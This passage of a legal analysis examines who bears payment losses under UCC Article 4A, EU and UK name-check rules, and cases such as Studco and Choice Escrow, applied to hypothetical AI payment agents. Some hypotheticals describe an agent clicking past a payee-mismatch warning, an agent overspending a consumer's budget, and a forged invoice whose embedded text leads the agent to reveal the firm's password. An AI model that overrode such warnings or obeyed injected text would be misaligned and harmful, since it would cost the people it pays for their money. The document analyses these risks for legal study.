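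A deployer that is not a bank should be in much the same position. The firm can argue that the agent failed to do what the deployer promised, and that one correct instruction should have produced one payment. The firm's claim is weaker in Case 1, where the agent paid the sum the employee typed. The limit on damages in section 4A-305 protects receiving banks, so a deployer that wants similar protection must get it from its contract or another rule.

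The position is less clear if the bank supplied the agent under a separate service agreement. The firm would sue under that agreement, as it would sue any software company. The bank would reply that the dispute concerns a payment order and that Article 4A provides the only remedy. The firm's argument seems stronger if the agent made its mistake before any payment order existed, for instance by choosing the wrong invoice. If the bank received an order and sent a different one, section 4A-303 covers the error directly, and the firm would struggle to claim lost profits under the service agreement unless the bank had expressly agreed in writing to pay them.

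## Who loses when the payee's name and account number disagree?

In Case 2, an employee tells the firm's agent to pay the supplier $10,000 but gives it a stranger's account number. The agent copies both into the payment order, so the stranger's bank receives an order with the supplier's name and the stranger's number. Under section 4A-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the bank can usually rely on the number. The firm will usually lose the $10,000 unless the stranger gives it back.

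### Paying by number

The D.C. Council's *Misdescription of beneficiary* prints the section with its official comment. The beneficiary's bank cannot accept an order that refers to a nonexistent or unidentifiable person or account, and every sender in the chain gets its money back. The firm therefore loses no money if the wrong digits match no account.

If the name and number identify two different people, these rules apply:

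1. The beneficiary's bank may pay the account with that number if it does not know of the conflict. It has no duty to compare the name and number.
2. If the bank knows of the conflict, or pays the person named, the order takes effect only if the originator owed the money to whoever received it. Otherwise the senders owe nothing and the bank bears the loss.
3. Where the bank was allowed to pay by number, an originator that is itself a bank must pay for its order.
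4. Any other originator can refuse to pay if it proves that the account holder was not entitled to the money. It loses this right if its own bank proves that it had notice, before the bank accepted the order, that payment might go by number even if the name was different.
5. Whichever of the two bears the loss, the originator or its bank, can try to recover the money from the person paid, under the law of restitution.

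The notice in the fourth rule concerns how banks process payments in general, so the firm's bank doesn't have to show that anyone at the firm knew about this particular mismatch. A single signed statement is enough, and it covers every later order. The drafters asked for a signed "writing", the word used in the South Carolina Senate's 1995 text. The current D.C. version and the New York State Senate's *Misdescription of Beneficiary* instead accept a signed "record", which can be electronic. So a firm may have given up this protection in its account paperwork years before it had an AI agent.

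### A mutual fund, a thief and a gem merchant

In an example from the official comment, a thief posing as Doe asks a mutual fund to redeem Doe's shares and wire the proceeds to Doe's account, number 12345. That account actually belongs to Roe, a gem merchant who has agreed to sell gems to the thief and is waiting for payment. The fund orders the transfer, Roe's bank credits account 12345, and Roe hands over the gems in good faith.

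If Roe's bank did not know that the account wasn't Doe's, the fund's bank must pay Roe's bank. The fund must then reimburse its own bank if it had notice that payment might be made by account number. Otherwise, the fund's bank bears the loss. Roe can keep the money because Roe gave the gems in exchange for it, so whoever bears the loss can pursue only the thief. But if Roe was part of the fraud, Roe must repay the money.

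If Roe's bank knew about the conflict and credited Roe anyway, it has not accepted the order, so neither the fund nor the fund's bank owes anything. Roe's bank is left with a claim against the thief.

Whether the fund was careless makes no difference in any of these versions. The drafters still thought it fair for a fund that had notice to bear the loss, because the fund dealt with the impostor and could have declined to use an account number it wasn't sure about.

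The stranger in Case 2 has probably given nothing for the $10,000 and should have to return it, but the money may be gone. In *Innovative Telecom LLC v Spin Capital LLC*, a New York case, a company took months to notice that a wire had gone to the wrong account. By then a creditor of the account holder had seized the remaining $999,974, and the court dismissed the company's claims against that creditor.

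### The argument from cheap automation

The beneficiary's bank is well placed to catch the error in Case 2, because it knows who holds the account. The official comment explains why the drafters did not require it to check. Banks' machines read the number and credit the account without anyone reading the order, and the name "plays no part in the process of payment". A duty to compare the name and number would bring back manual handling, which the drafters considered expensive and prone to error, and would eliminate the savings from automation.

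This argument assumes that only a person can check whether a name matches the account holder. It also doesn't explain why the section gives the same protection to a bank that processes orders by hand.

A bank whose staff handle payments is more likely to know that a name and account number don't match, so a fully automated bank can usually end the case earlier. The Banking Law Journal (2019) describes a case from 2000 in which employees had reviewed the transfers, and a federal appeals court held that the parties needed a trial on what the bank knew. In a 2004 California case, a bank with a partly automated system won, but only after a trial court had considered the evidence and found no actual knowledge.

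### Warnings that nobody read

The assumption that comparing names requires a person was out of date by the time the Fourth Circuit decided *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025). In October 2018, Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, received an emailed request to send future payments to an account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Newport News, Virginia. The request seemed to come from Olympic Steel, Studco's supplier for more than nine years.

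There were several signs of fraud. The email came from olysteel.net instead of olysteel.com, and the telephone numbers were in western New York and Connecticut, although Olympic was based in Ohio. Studco sent four payments totalling $558,868.71 without checking with Olympic. The account belonged to Lesa Taylor, who had answered a job advertisement and apparently believed she was handling money for a real estate business. The scammers got away with the money, and Studco still had to pay Olympic.

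The credit union's software had compared the names and stored a warning for Studco's payments: "Tape name does not contain file last name TAYLOR". But it generated hundreds to thousands of such warnings a day, some for just a missing initial. It alerted no one, and staff did not routinely read the reports.

The trial judge ordered 1st Advantage to repay Studco, reasoning that a credit union with sensible routines would have noticed the conflict when the first payment arrived. The Fourth Circuit reversed in March 2025. Under the Code, "knowledge" means actual knowledge, and no individual at the credit union knew of the conflict. The trial judge had relied on a provision that refers to an organisation's due diligence, but the appeals court read it as determining when information reaches an organisation, not as treating what the organisation should have known as actual knowledge. Since a bank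 has no duty to compare names, it also has no duty to set up routines for doing so.

Judge Wynn agreed with this reading of the Code but not with the majority's view of the evidence. On October 25, two overseas transfers that Taylor attempted set off a federal sanctions alert, and the compliance manager opened an investigation that covered the account's history. Studco's last two payments, worth more than $150,000, arrived in November. Wynn thought a factfinder could infer that an employee had seen the earlier warnings by then.

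Wynn still voted for the credit union, because in his view a sender can claim a refund only from the bank it paid. Studco would have to recover from its own bank, JPMorgan Chase, which could then recover from 1st Advantage. By Wynn's count, one other federal appeals court and nearly every district court to consider the question had taken the same view. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, a claimant called Corrigan sued Chase as the bank that received its money, then asked to add the bank that had sent it to the suit.

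The US Supreme Court declined to hear Studco's appeal on October 6, 2025, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025). The Fourth Circuit's decision therefore stands, but it doesn't bind courts outside that circuit, and some of them have taken a broader view of what a bank knows. In 2023, for example, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let a claim proceed on the allegation that a bank knew what was in its own account records.

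In *Elkin Valley Baptist Church v. PNC Bank, N.A.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania also allowed a claim based on a broad view of knowledge. A North Carolina church had wired $793,876.10 to what it thought was its builder's account at PNC, and got back only $17,939. The judge drew partly on the trial ruling in *Studco*, which the Fourth Circuit has since reversed. The church's claim against its own bank, FNB, may hold up better. The church alleges that FNB never told it that payment might be made by account number even if the name didn't match, which FNB disputes. If the church is right, it can recover its money from FNB whether or not PNC knew of the conflict. FNB would then bear the loss unless PNC knew, in which case the loss would pass to PNC.

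A bank may also face a claim for what it does after crediting the account. The Texas Bankers Association's *Bank's Blind Eye* describes a case in which a bank flagged an account as suspicious, received a misdirected transfer into it a few weeks later, and then let someone withdraw the whole sum in cashier's checks. The Seventh Circuit revived a negligence claim against the bank.

### What does a bank know when its software reads both fields?

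Suppose the stranger's bank in Case 2 uses an AI agent to process incoming orders, and the agent writes in its log that the account holder is not the supplier, then credits the account anyway. Under *Studco*, the bank probably doesn't know of the conflict, because both the majority and Wynn considered whether an individual employee knew. The credit union's software in that case had also recorded the mismatch in plain words.

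There is an argument for treating the agent differently, because a language model could discard trivial warnings. The credit union's software gave the same kind of warning for a missing initial as for a completely different name, and the Fourth Circuit feared gridlock if staff had to examine them all. If a model reduced 2,000 warnings a day to a dozen serious ones, an employee could deal with them in a morning.

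But if an employee reads the list, the bank has actual knowledge of the mismatch and bears the loss if it then pays a stranger. The law firm Katten called its note on the case *The More You Know Can Hurt You*. The rule was meant to encourage banks to make good use of machines, yet a bank is legally safer if it never produces the list or leaves it unread.

A court might avoid this result by holding that an agent with the power to stop a payment takes the place of the employee whose knowledge would have counted. That would be a bold step, because the majority in *Quoine* held that a program knows nothing and looked to its programmer's knowledge instead. It would also be hard to reconcile with the section's statement that the bank "need not determine" whether the name and number match. A legislature could change the rule more cleanly.

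The test for the firm is notice, which is easier to prove than knowledge. Under the Code's general definitions, a person has notice of a fact if someone has notified them of it or they have reason to know it from other facts they know. The firm's bank can use any admissible evidence, which might include the agent's log. A language model may well have learned from its training text that banks pay by number, and the agent might mention this in the log before sending the order. Such a remark probably doesn't give the firm notice if nobody there read it, but a bank without a signed statement would have good reason to argue that it does.

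The bank's position is stronger if the agent itself accepted the bank's terms, for example when it opened an account or clicked through an update. American law gives effect to contracts that electronic agents make, so the firm may have signed a notice that none of its employees has seen.

The firm can also lose its protection if its agent leaves out the payee's name. If the tool call has a field for the account number but none for the name, the order that reaches the bank contains no contradiction. The notice rule protects only an originator whose own order described the payee inconsistently, so the firm would owe the $10,000 even if its bank had never told it that payment might be made by number.

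### The European name check

European law also traditionally left this risk with the payer. Under Article 88 of the EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive, a bank that followed the account number it was given was not liable if the number was wrong. A 2024 regulation keeps that protection only for banks that offer the payer a name check first.

Article 5c has applied to banks in the euro area since October 9, 2025, and will apply to those in other EU countries from July 9, 2027. When a payer enters a name and an account number, the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether they match. It must do this for free, through whatever channel the payer uses, before the payer can authorise the transfer. If the name almost matches, the bank shows the payer the account holder's real name. If it does not match, the bank warns the payer that the money might go to somebody else. The payer can still authorise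 the transfer.

This answers much of the drafters' objection about cost. The warnings accumulated at 1st Advantage, where no one knew whom Studco meant to pay. Article 5c requires each warning to go to the payer, who does know, while the money is still in the account. Checking the name against the account number need not slow payments much either, since the same regulation requires instant transfers to arrive within ten seconds of the bank's receiving the order. The remaining drawback is that a firm whose suppliers trade under other names may see so many warnings that it stops reading them.

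If the payer's bank fails to carry out the check and the money goes to the wrong recipient as a result, it must refund the payer without delay. If the payee's bank is at fault, for instance because it wrongly reported a match, it must compensate the payer's bank. Whether the payer can recover any further loss depends on the law governing its contract with its bank. If the check worked and the payer ignored the warning, the payer bears the loss. Banks must tell customers in advance how ignoring a warning affects their right to a refund.

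Businesses can also opt out of the check when they submit several payments together. The bank must warn them of the risk, and they can opt back in at any time.

Applied to Case 2, the two regimes give these results if the stranger cannot repay the money:

| What happened | United States, section 4A-207 | Euro area, Article 5c |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bank compared the name and number | Firm, if its bank proves notice; otherwise the firm's bank | Firm's bank |
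| The stranger's bank has software that found the conflict, but the bank told nobody | The same, if the court follows *Studco* | Stranger's bank, after the firm's bank has refunded the firm |
| The firm's bank warned of a mismatch and the firm paid anyway | Firm, if the warning or an earlier notice explained that payment may go by number | Firm |
| The firm had opted out of checks on a batch | No equivalent rule; notice decides | Firm |

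The American results assume that no employee of the stranger's bank knew of the conflict, and that the firm had no agreement with its own bank to check for unfamiliar account numbers. Under such an agreement, section 4A-205 might move the loss to the firm's bank.

British banks have had a similar service, Confirmation of Payee, since 2020, when the Payment Systems Regulator required the six largest banking groups to introduce it. The payer sees whether the name matches, nearly matches or does not match, then decides whether to pay. Separate rules cover reimbursement for fraud victims.

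The misdirected payments these checks prevent are hard to count, because when a payer sees a warning and corrects the account number, there is no loss to count. The European Commission must report on the EU regulation by October 2028, but that report may not help, because the required evaluation covers bank charges and sanctions screening and doesn't mention the name check.

The EU may soon stop letting payers decide whether to go ahead after a mismatch. The European Parliament is considering a May 2026 text of a new Payment Services Regulation (European Parliament, 2026). According to TechRadar's *EU clamps down on online fraud and hidden fees*, the agreed rules require banks to reject a payment if the name and number do not match. That would protect the firm in Case 2 completely, but it would also block some payments to the right supplier under a slightly wrong name.

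### The agent that clicks past the warning

Suppose the firm's bank is in the euro area and shows a mismatch warning, and the firm's agent presses "continue" because its task is to make the payment. Article 5c requires the bank to notify the payer, and the firm could argue that it was never notified because no one there saw the warning. That argument seems weak if the agent was using the firm's own login, because the bank showed the warning where it was supposed to and the firm had chosen to use software instead of a person who would have read it.

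An American bank that voluntarily displayed this kind of warning would strengthen its position, because the warning could count as notice. The firm would again have to explain why a warning shown to its agent did not count as notice to the firm.

The European result can change if the deployer is a payment initiation service provider, a company that places payment orders with a customer's bank at the customer's request. If such a provider supplies the payee's name or number itself, Article 5c requires it to make sure the information is correct. If the employee had asked the agent only to pay the supplier, and the agent had found the stranger's number in an outdated directory, the firm's bank would have to refund the firm and could then recover the money from the deployer. In Case 2 the employee provided the number, so the deployer would argue that it merely passed it on.

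If the deployer is an ordinary software company, the firm has to rely on its contract with the deployer, and here the warning helps the firm. The instruction contradicted itself, and the agent may have had no way to discover this until the warning appeared. A message to the employee would then have resolved the contradiction in a minute. A human agent who proceeded despite the warning would have trouble meeting the standard in *European Asian Bank*, which favours asking when an instruction is plainly unclear and there is time. Between the firm and the deployer, Case 2 would then include an execution error as well as the employee's mistake, because the firm had asked for a payment to the supplier and the agent sent the money despite a warning that it might go to someone else.

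If the bank gave no warning, the firm's claim depends on what else the agent could see. If the ledger showed that the firm had paid the supplier every month for three years using the same account number, the firm can argue that a competent payment agent would have queried the new one. An agent that could see only the employee's message would have had no earlier number to compare with the new one.

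The deployer has a better defence if the firm told the agent to ignore warnings or opted out of the check for batch payments. A firm that pays 300 invoices in one file may opt out to avoid interruptions, which is also why it uses an agent. Its bank can then pay the stranger without comparing the name and account number and still comply with Article 5c.

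## When is a customer bound by a payment order it did not authorise?

A name check concerns the payee, but a bank also needs some assurance that the order came from its customer. Since most orders arrive as electronic messages, it relies on passwords, codes and devices. If the bank and the customer agreed on a sound way of verifying orders, and the bank followed it in good faith, the customer must usually pay for any order that passed, even one from a thief.

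A firm that wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers has to give the agent a way to pass these checks. The checks then cannot separate the payments the firm wanted from those it did not.

### Two uses of a security procedure

Section 4A-201, as printed in the New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* (2025), defines a security procedure as one that a bank and its customer have agreed on to verify that an order is the customer's or to detect errors in the order's content or transmission. Checks that the bank runs purely on its own initiative do not count.

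A password checks who sent a payment order, and a rule that flags repeated order numbers checks for errors. A callback can do both. If a bank employee telephones the firm to ask whether it ordered a payment of $100,000, the firm can confirm that it sent the order and has a chance to notice if the amount is wrong.

A procedure must be commercially reasonable before it can bind a customer to an unauthorised order. This standard concerns only the first purpose, because section 4A-202 requires the procedure to be a reasonable way of "providing security against unauthorized payment orders". A bank with excellent passwords and no error checks can therefore satisfy it.

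### Authorised orders and verified orders

Under Section 4A-202, set out in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), a bank can hold its customer to an order in two ways. The simpler is to show that the customer authorised the order or that agency law binds the customer to it.

The official comment in the South Carolina Senate's journal gives the example of a letter that appears to carry a company officer's signature. The company must pay if the officer did sign and had authority to order payments. Otherwise, it may still have to pay under estoppel, which stops people from denying something they allowed others to believe. Someone who knows an impostor is claiming to act for them and could easily warn the bank, but doesn't, may lose the right to object.

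A customer may not be entitled to a refund of an unauthorised payment that did it no harm. In *Gatoil v. Forest Hill State Bank*, a 1986 Maryland case that the comment describes, a member of a joint venture ordered a payment without authority. The payment went toward a debt the venture owed, and the court refused to make the bank refund the money.

The drafters expected agency law to be of little use for electronic orders. An employee who sees a message on a screen cannot tell who sent it or what authority that person had. Section 4A-202 therefore gives the bank a second way to hold the customer to an order, if four things are true:

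1. The bank and the customer agreed to verify orders through a security procedure.
2. The procedure is commercially reasonable.
3. The bank accepted the order in good faith.
4. The bank complied with the procedure, and with any instruction from the customer restricting the orders it may accept.

The order then takes effect as the customer's "whether or not authorized". The bank must prove the third and fourth conditions. It cannot use its account agreement to avoid these requirements, though it may agree in writing to bear more of the loss than the statute requires.

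The comment applies the rule to three frauds. A stranger may send an order in the customer's name, intercept a genuine order and change the payee, or send a false amendment after a genuine order has arrived. If the bank did not verify the fraudulent message, it bears the loss unless the customer's own conduct creates an estoppel. If the bank verified the message properly, the customer ordinarily bears the loss.

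The drafters wanted to encourage both sides to take precautions. Banks choose which security procedures to offer and can best judge whether they work, so a bank that does not offer a reasonable one accepts orders at its own risk. Only customers can supervise their employees and protect their passwords.

The fourth condition lets customers restrict payments from their accounts. A firm can set a maximum amount for any payment, or give the bank a list of approved payees and forbid payments to anyone else. A bank that ignores such a restriction cannot rely on verification to bind the customer, unless the restriction conflicts with their agreement or arrives too late for the bank to act on it.

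### What makes a procedure commercially reasonable?

A judge decides, as a matter of law, whether a security procedure is commercially reasonable, so that banks can predict the answer. Section 4A-202 directs the judge to consider the customer's wishes, what the bank knows of the customer's circumstances, the alternative procedures the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers generally use. The customer's circumstances include the size, type and frequency of its usual payments.

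A procedure does not have to be the best available. According to the comment in the South Carolina Senate's journal, the drafters wanted banks to take reasonable precautions without becoming "insurers against fraud". A large city bank may have to offer the most advanced protection to a customer that moves millions every day, whereas a small country bank may not have to. But a procedure that falls below prevailing standards of good practice for the kind of bank using it should fail.

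If a customer refuses a reasonable procedure offered by the bank and chooses a weaker one, the law treats the weaker one as reasonable too, provided the customer expressly agreed to be bound by any order that passes it. The original text required that agreement to be in writing.

### Three stolen logins

Courts have worked out most of the details in cases about thieves who obtained an employee's login. Three of the best known are *Experi-Metal, Inc. v. Comerica Bank* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2011), *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (First Circuit, 2012) and *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (Eighth Circuit, 2014).

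| Customer and bank | Procedure in use | Amount sent | Amount not recovered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experi-Metal and Comerica | Login and a secure token | $1,901,269 | $561,399 | Procedure reasonable, but the bank bore the loss because it did not prove good faith |
| Patco and Ocean Bank | Passwords, device recognition, risk scores and security questions | $588,851 | $345,444 | Procedure unreasonable; the parties later settled |
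| Choice Escrow and BancorpSouth | Passwords and device recognition, after the customer refused a second approver | $440,000 | $440,000 | Customer bore the loss |

Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, held buyers' money until their property purchases closed. Its bank offered "dual control", under which one employee enters a payment and another approves it using a separate login. Choice declined and signed a waiver. In November 2009 one of its directors, Jim Payne, forwarded a warning about online theft and asked the bank to limit foreign transfers. The bank replied that it could not block foreign transfers without also blocking domestic ones, and recommended dual control again. Payne refused because an employee was often alone in the office, which would make the system difficult "unless we all shared pass words".

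The following March, a thief used a virus to capture an employee's password and imitate the employee's computer, then sent $440,000 to Cyprus. The Eighth Circuit held that the bank's offer of dual control had been reasonable. The second employee did not have to be present when the first entered a payment and could have approved it later that day. Choice had knowingly taken the greater risk and could not pass the loss to the bank. The court also let the bank seek its attorney's fees from Choice under an indemnity clause in their agreement.

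The court rejected Choice's argument that a reasonable procedure must include a person who looks at each order for anything unusual. Judges use the size and frequency of a customer's payments to assess a procedure, but a bank need not weigh those factors every time an order arrives. The memo line on the stolen payment read "invoice:equipment", though Choice had little use for equipment. BancorpSouth had about 400,000 checking account customers, and the court did not expect its staff to remember what each of them did for a living.

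Ocean Bank had software that looked for unusual payments by scoring each of Patco's transactions from 0 to 1,000 according to the computer used, the amount and Patco's habits. Patco, a small building contractor in Maine, used online banking mainly for its Friday payroll. It had never made a payroll payment above $36,634.74, and its scores had ranged from 10 to 214. On May 7, 2009, thieves ordered a payment of $56,594 from an unfamiliar computer to people Patco had never paid, and the software scored it 790. Nobody at the bank looked at the score, and the thieves sent five more orders over the following week.

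The software was supposed to ask extra security questions when a payment looked risky. But in 2008 the bank had lowered the amount that triggered the questions from $100,000 to $1, so Patco's employees had to answer them for every payment. This would have given a program recording their keystrokes many chances to capture the answers, though the parties disputed whether such a program caused the theft. It also meant that suspicious payments triggered the same questions as ordinary ones. The First Circuit held that these failures together made the procedure unreasonable, especially since similar banks commonly used password-generating devices or had staff review suspicious payments.

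This is almost the reverse of *Studco*, in which unread warnings did not make the credit union liable. Under section 4A-202, the quality of the procedure matters, and a procedure that produces warnings which are then ignored is a poor one. A bank could therefore avoid liability when it receives a misdirected payment but be liable for a stolen one, even if it handled the warnings in the same way.

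The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court without ordering the bank to pay. It noted disputes about whether Patco had missed email alerts and shared responsibility for the theft, and suggested that the parties consider settling. According to Mintz (2012), the bank agreed to pay about $390,000, covering the unrecovered money and interest.

Comerica lost even though its procedure was reasonable. On the morning of January 22, 2009, Experi-Metal's controller, Keith Maslowski, responded to a fraudulent email by entering his login details and token code on a fake website. By 2:02 p.m. the thief had ordered more than ninety payments, most of them to places such as Russia and Estonia, and had funded them by moving $5 million out of an Experi-Metal account that had been empty that morning. J.P. Morgan Chase called Comerica at about 11:30 a.m. to report suspicious payments, but Comerica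 did not end the thief's online session until 2:05 p.m.

Maslowski had authority to order transfers and Comerica had followed its procedure, so the outcome depended on whether the bank had acted in good faith. Under the Code, good faith requires both honesty and "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". Nobody doubted that Comerica's staff were honest, but the judge found that the bank had not proved what a fair bank would do in such an emergency, or that it had met that standard. Comerica's expert lacked experience of online fraud. The judge was inclined to think that a fair bank would have stopped the payments sooner, given that the customer had a $5 million overdraft and had sent only two wires in the previous two years.

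*Experi-Metal* offers customers some protection against a bank that mechanically follows its procedure despite extraordinary activity. But it is a trial court decision, and it rests heavily on the bank's failure to produce evidence. The Eighth Circuit distinguished it in *Choice Escrow*, which involved a single transfer of $440,000 that was not the largest the customer had made. The court also held that the good-faith requirement covers little when software runs the procedure and employees have no discretion.

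### When the customer can still get a refund

A customer is not bound by a properly verified order it did not authorise if it can prove that the security breach did not come from its side. Under section 4A-203, reproduced in Public.Law's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, the customer must show that no one it ever entrusted with payment orders or the security procedure caused the order, even indirectly. It must show the same for anyone who gained access to its transmitting facilities, or who obtained the information needed to defeat the procedure from a source the customer controlled.

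How the thief got the information does not matter, nor does whether the customer was careless. Maslowski gave away his own login, so Experi-Metal could not use this exception. A customer would have a better case if a dishonest bank employee had sold the customer's password, or if a thief had taken it from the bank's computers.

When the bank has no right to payment, section 4A-204 requires it to refund the money with interest. As with a bank's own error, the customer has at most 90 days to report the order, and a customer that reports late loses only the interest. According to the comment in the South Carolina Senate's journal, a customer should notice a wholly unauthorised payment of $1,000,000 well before 90 days, but may take longer if somebody altered only the payee of a genuine order.

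The First Circuit left open whether a customer like Patco might have other duties when the bank's procedure was unreasonable. The official comment points strongly against any duty that would shift the loss, since the drafters said they did not intend to create one.

### An AI agent with the firm's login

A firm gives its AI agent the kind of login that the thieves in these cases had to steal. Suppose an employee correctly tells the agent to pay $10,000 and the agent orders $100,000. The order passes every check because it comes from the firm's own system with valid credentials. The firm is bound by the verified order even though nobody there authorised $100,000.

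Section 4A-203 probably doesn't help the firm either. The employee who gave the instruction was a person with duties concerning payments, and caused the order at least indirectly. This weakens any argument that no person of the listed kinds caused the order because the agent is not a "person". Under the statute, the "information" that can be used to defeat a security procedure also includes computer software, which suggests that a customer cannot avoid responsibility for its own systems just because they are machines.

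If the bank had no reasonable procedure, agency law would again govern the dispute. This might not help the firm much, even if the court treated the agent like a human assistant rather than an instrument. A firm that connects an agent to its account and lets it pay suppliers for months has given the bank good reason to think the agent is allowed to make payments.

In Case 5, the agent finds a forged invoice in the inbox and pays the forger $10,000. Unlike in the comment's three frauds, no stranger sent or altered the order. The deception occurred earlier, in the firm's process for deciding whom to pay, and the bank received a genuine order from the firm's system. The firm therefore owes the bank $10,000 and is in much the same position as Studco was after its staff believed a false email.

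A more elaborate forgery might include text that causes the agent to reveal the firm's password. If the forger then logs in and empties the account, the bank will compare the theft to the virus in *Choice Escrow*. The result is less certain if the forger steals the password from the deployer's servers, because the firm can argue that it did not control those servers. The bank would reply that the deployer was a person entrusted with the firm's payments, and that its weak security indirectly caused the theft. The statute supports both arguments.

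Agents also change what counts as suspicious. The thieves at Patco and Experi-Metal stood out because they used unfamiliar computers, worked quickly and paid people the customer had never paid. An AI agent may run on a deployer's server, send 300 payments in ten minutes at night and add new suppliers every week. A bank that knows its customer uses such an agent might reasonably stop treating speed as a warning sign, but it would then find it harder to notice if someone took control of the agent. If the bank hasn't been told about the agent, it may block ordinary payments. Since the customer's circumstances matter only if the bank knows of them, a firm has good reason to describe its agent to the bank in writing.

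The rule on refused procedures is likely to matter often. A bank could offer to require an employee's approval for each payment the agent prepares. Many firms will decline because they bought the agent to avoid this work. If the bank's offer was reasonable and the firm agreed to be bound without it, the firm will be in Choice's position. A firm that accepts dual control and then gives the agent both logins may be no safer, since a thief who takes over the agent can both enter and approve a payment. Payne mentioned this kind of password sharing as the only way to make the system convenient.

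### Why a perfect check lets the extra zero through

A procedure that identified senders perfectly would accept every order from the firm and reject all others. In Case 1, the employee types $100,000 and the agent sends the order. The procedure would be correct to accept it, because it came from the firm.

The same is true of the other cases when the firm's agent sends the order. The stranger's account number in Case 2, an order to pay the less urgent of two invoices, and both of the duplicate orders in Case 4 all arrive in genuine messages. Banks have spent a great deal on moving from passwords to tokens to fingerprints, but none of it would have changed the result in any of these cases. Better verification can even weaken the customer's position by making it easier for the bank to prove that the order binds the customer.

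Dual control is meant to stop thieves, but it sometimes catches mistakes too. An employee who checks payments against invoices will probably notice that $100,000 should be $10,000. A second AI agent that has only the mistaken instruction will approve the payment because the amounts match. A second approver needs a separate login to stop a thief, but can catch a mistake like this only with a separate source of information about what the firm owes. Section 4A-202 does not require such a source.

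A limit on the orders the bank may accept could help the firm more. Suppose the firm has told its bank to reject any payment above $50,000 unless the owner calls to approve it, and the employee has no authority to exceed that limit. The employee types the extra zero, the agent sends the order, and the bank pays $100,000 without hearing from the owner.

The bank cannot rely on verification, because it ignored the restriction. It also cannot easily rely on agency law, because it knew that an order of this size needed the owner's approval. The order looks unauthorised, so the bank would have to refund the payment under section 4A-204. The bank could still argue, as in *Gatoil*, that $10,000 of the payment went toward a genuine debt. If it succeeded, the firm would bear the $10,000 it already owed, and the bank would have to pursue the supplier for the other $90,000.

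This argument would be much weaker if the owner had typed the figure, because the bank could say that the one person able to lift the limit had ordered the payment. It also doesn't cover errors below the limit. A firm that usually pays $10,000 but sets its limit at $50,000 is still exposed if someone types $40,000 by mistake, while a limit of $11,000 may lead to several telephone calls a day.

### The 2022 amendments and the committee on payment fraud

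In 2022 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the American states, and the American Law Institute amended the Code, partly to take account of new technology. They changed Article 4A only slightly. According to the Oklahoma Bar Journal, the amendments replaced older references to writing with "record" and clarified what a security procedure requires. New York's version took effect on June 3, 2026.

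The new definition adds symbols, sounds and biometrics to the methods a security procedure may use. It also provides that requiring an order to come from a known email address, IP address (the number that identifies a device on a network) or telephone number is not by itself a security procedure. The Washington State Legislature summarises this change similarly. A bank that recognised a firm's AI agent only by the address of the deployer's server would therefore have no security procedure, and could bind the firm only through agency law.

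Another change may matter more to firms that use AI agents. The definition now states that a procedure may impose obligations on the bank or the customer, and the bank must prove only that it met its own obligations. Suppose the agreed procedure requires two employees to approve each payment, but the firm gives both logins to its agent. Under the old wording, the firm might have argued that nobody had followed the procedure, because two employees never approved the order. In New York, the bank can now answer that the firm was responsible for those approvals and that the bank met its own obligations.

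None of these amendments deals with software that composes payment orders, or makes commercial reasonableness depend on catching mistakes.

The same two bodies have since reopened the question of who bears payment losses. On February 6, 2026, the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced a joint committee on fraudulent checks and wire transfers. The committee is to study, "on a fast track", how Articles 3, 4 and 4A allocate losses from such fraud. It may draft changes to the Code or its official comments, or recommend a separate commentary or report.

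In April 2026 the Uniform Law Commission still included the project, under the label "Payment Fraud", in *Study Committees*, its list of projects for which it is considering whether to draft legislation. The entry gave no proposed text. The committee's subject covers the forged invoice in Case 5 and the name mismatch in *Studco*. It does not cover an honest typing error or a duplicate payment by a malfunctioning agent, so even an ambitious reform of the fraud rules could leave Cases 1 and 4 as they are.

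### Different rules for consumers

Consumers generally have more protection than firms against thieves, but not necessarily against their own agents. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A transfer does not count as unauthorised under the regulation if the consumer gave the person who made it an access device, such as a card or login, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide by the law firm Goodwin, applies this rule to AI agents and concludes that a payment is authorised even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended.

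If a consumer gives a shopping agent a bank login and a budget of $200, and the agent spends $900, the bank does not have to return the extra $700. Arguing that the agent isn't a "person" seems unlikely to help the consumer. If the consumer gave the login to the deployer, the deployer is a person. If the consumer used the software as a tool, the bank can treat the payment as the consumer's own.

The consumer may fare better if the agent pays by credit card. Regulation Z treats a card payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But a consumer can still dispute a purchase because they did not accept the goods, or because the seller did not deliver them as agreed. When such a dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss in practice. Goodwin expects that some consumers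 will claim a delivery problem when they only dislike what their agent chose.

The bank's or card issuer's position is therefore fairly clear, and Goodwin calls disputes between users and their financial institutions "largely settled". That seems right for the extra $700, but less obviously so for a login stolen from a deployer's servers, where the consumer gave the device to one person and another used it.

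British law puts more of the burden on the payment company than American law does. As Coyle explains, a bank or other payment provider must refund an unauthorised payment unless it can show that the consumer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. It must also prove that it authenticated the payment properly. Under Article 4A, an American firm may have to pay for a thief's order even if it took all reasonable care of its password. But a British consumer who hands over a card and PIN without restriction may be found to have authorised the payments that follow. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles such complaints, has found this in some cases, though it often sides with consumers when the pattern of payments suggests fraud.

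Britain goes further to protect victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into making a payment themselves. The reimbursement rules still treat the payment as authorised and leave in place the bank's duty under *Philipp* to carry out a clear instruction, but they compensate the deceived payer afterwards.

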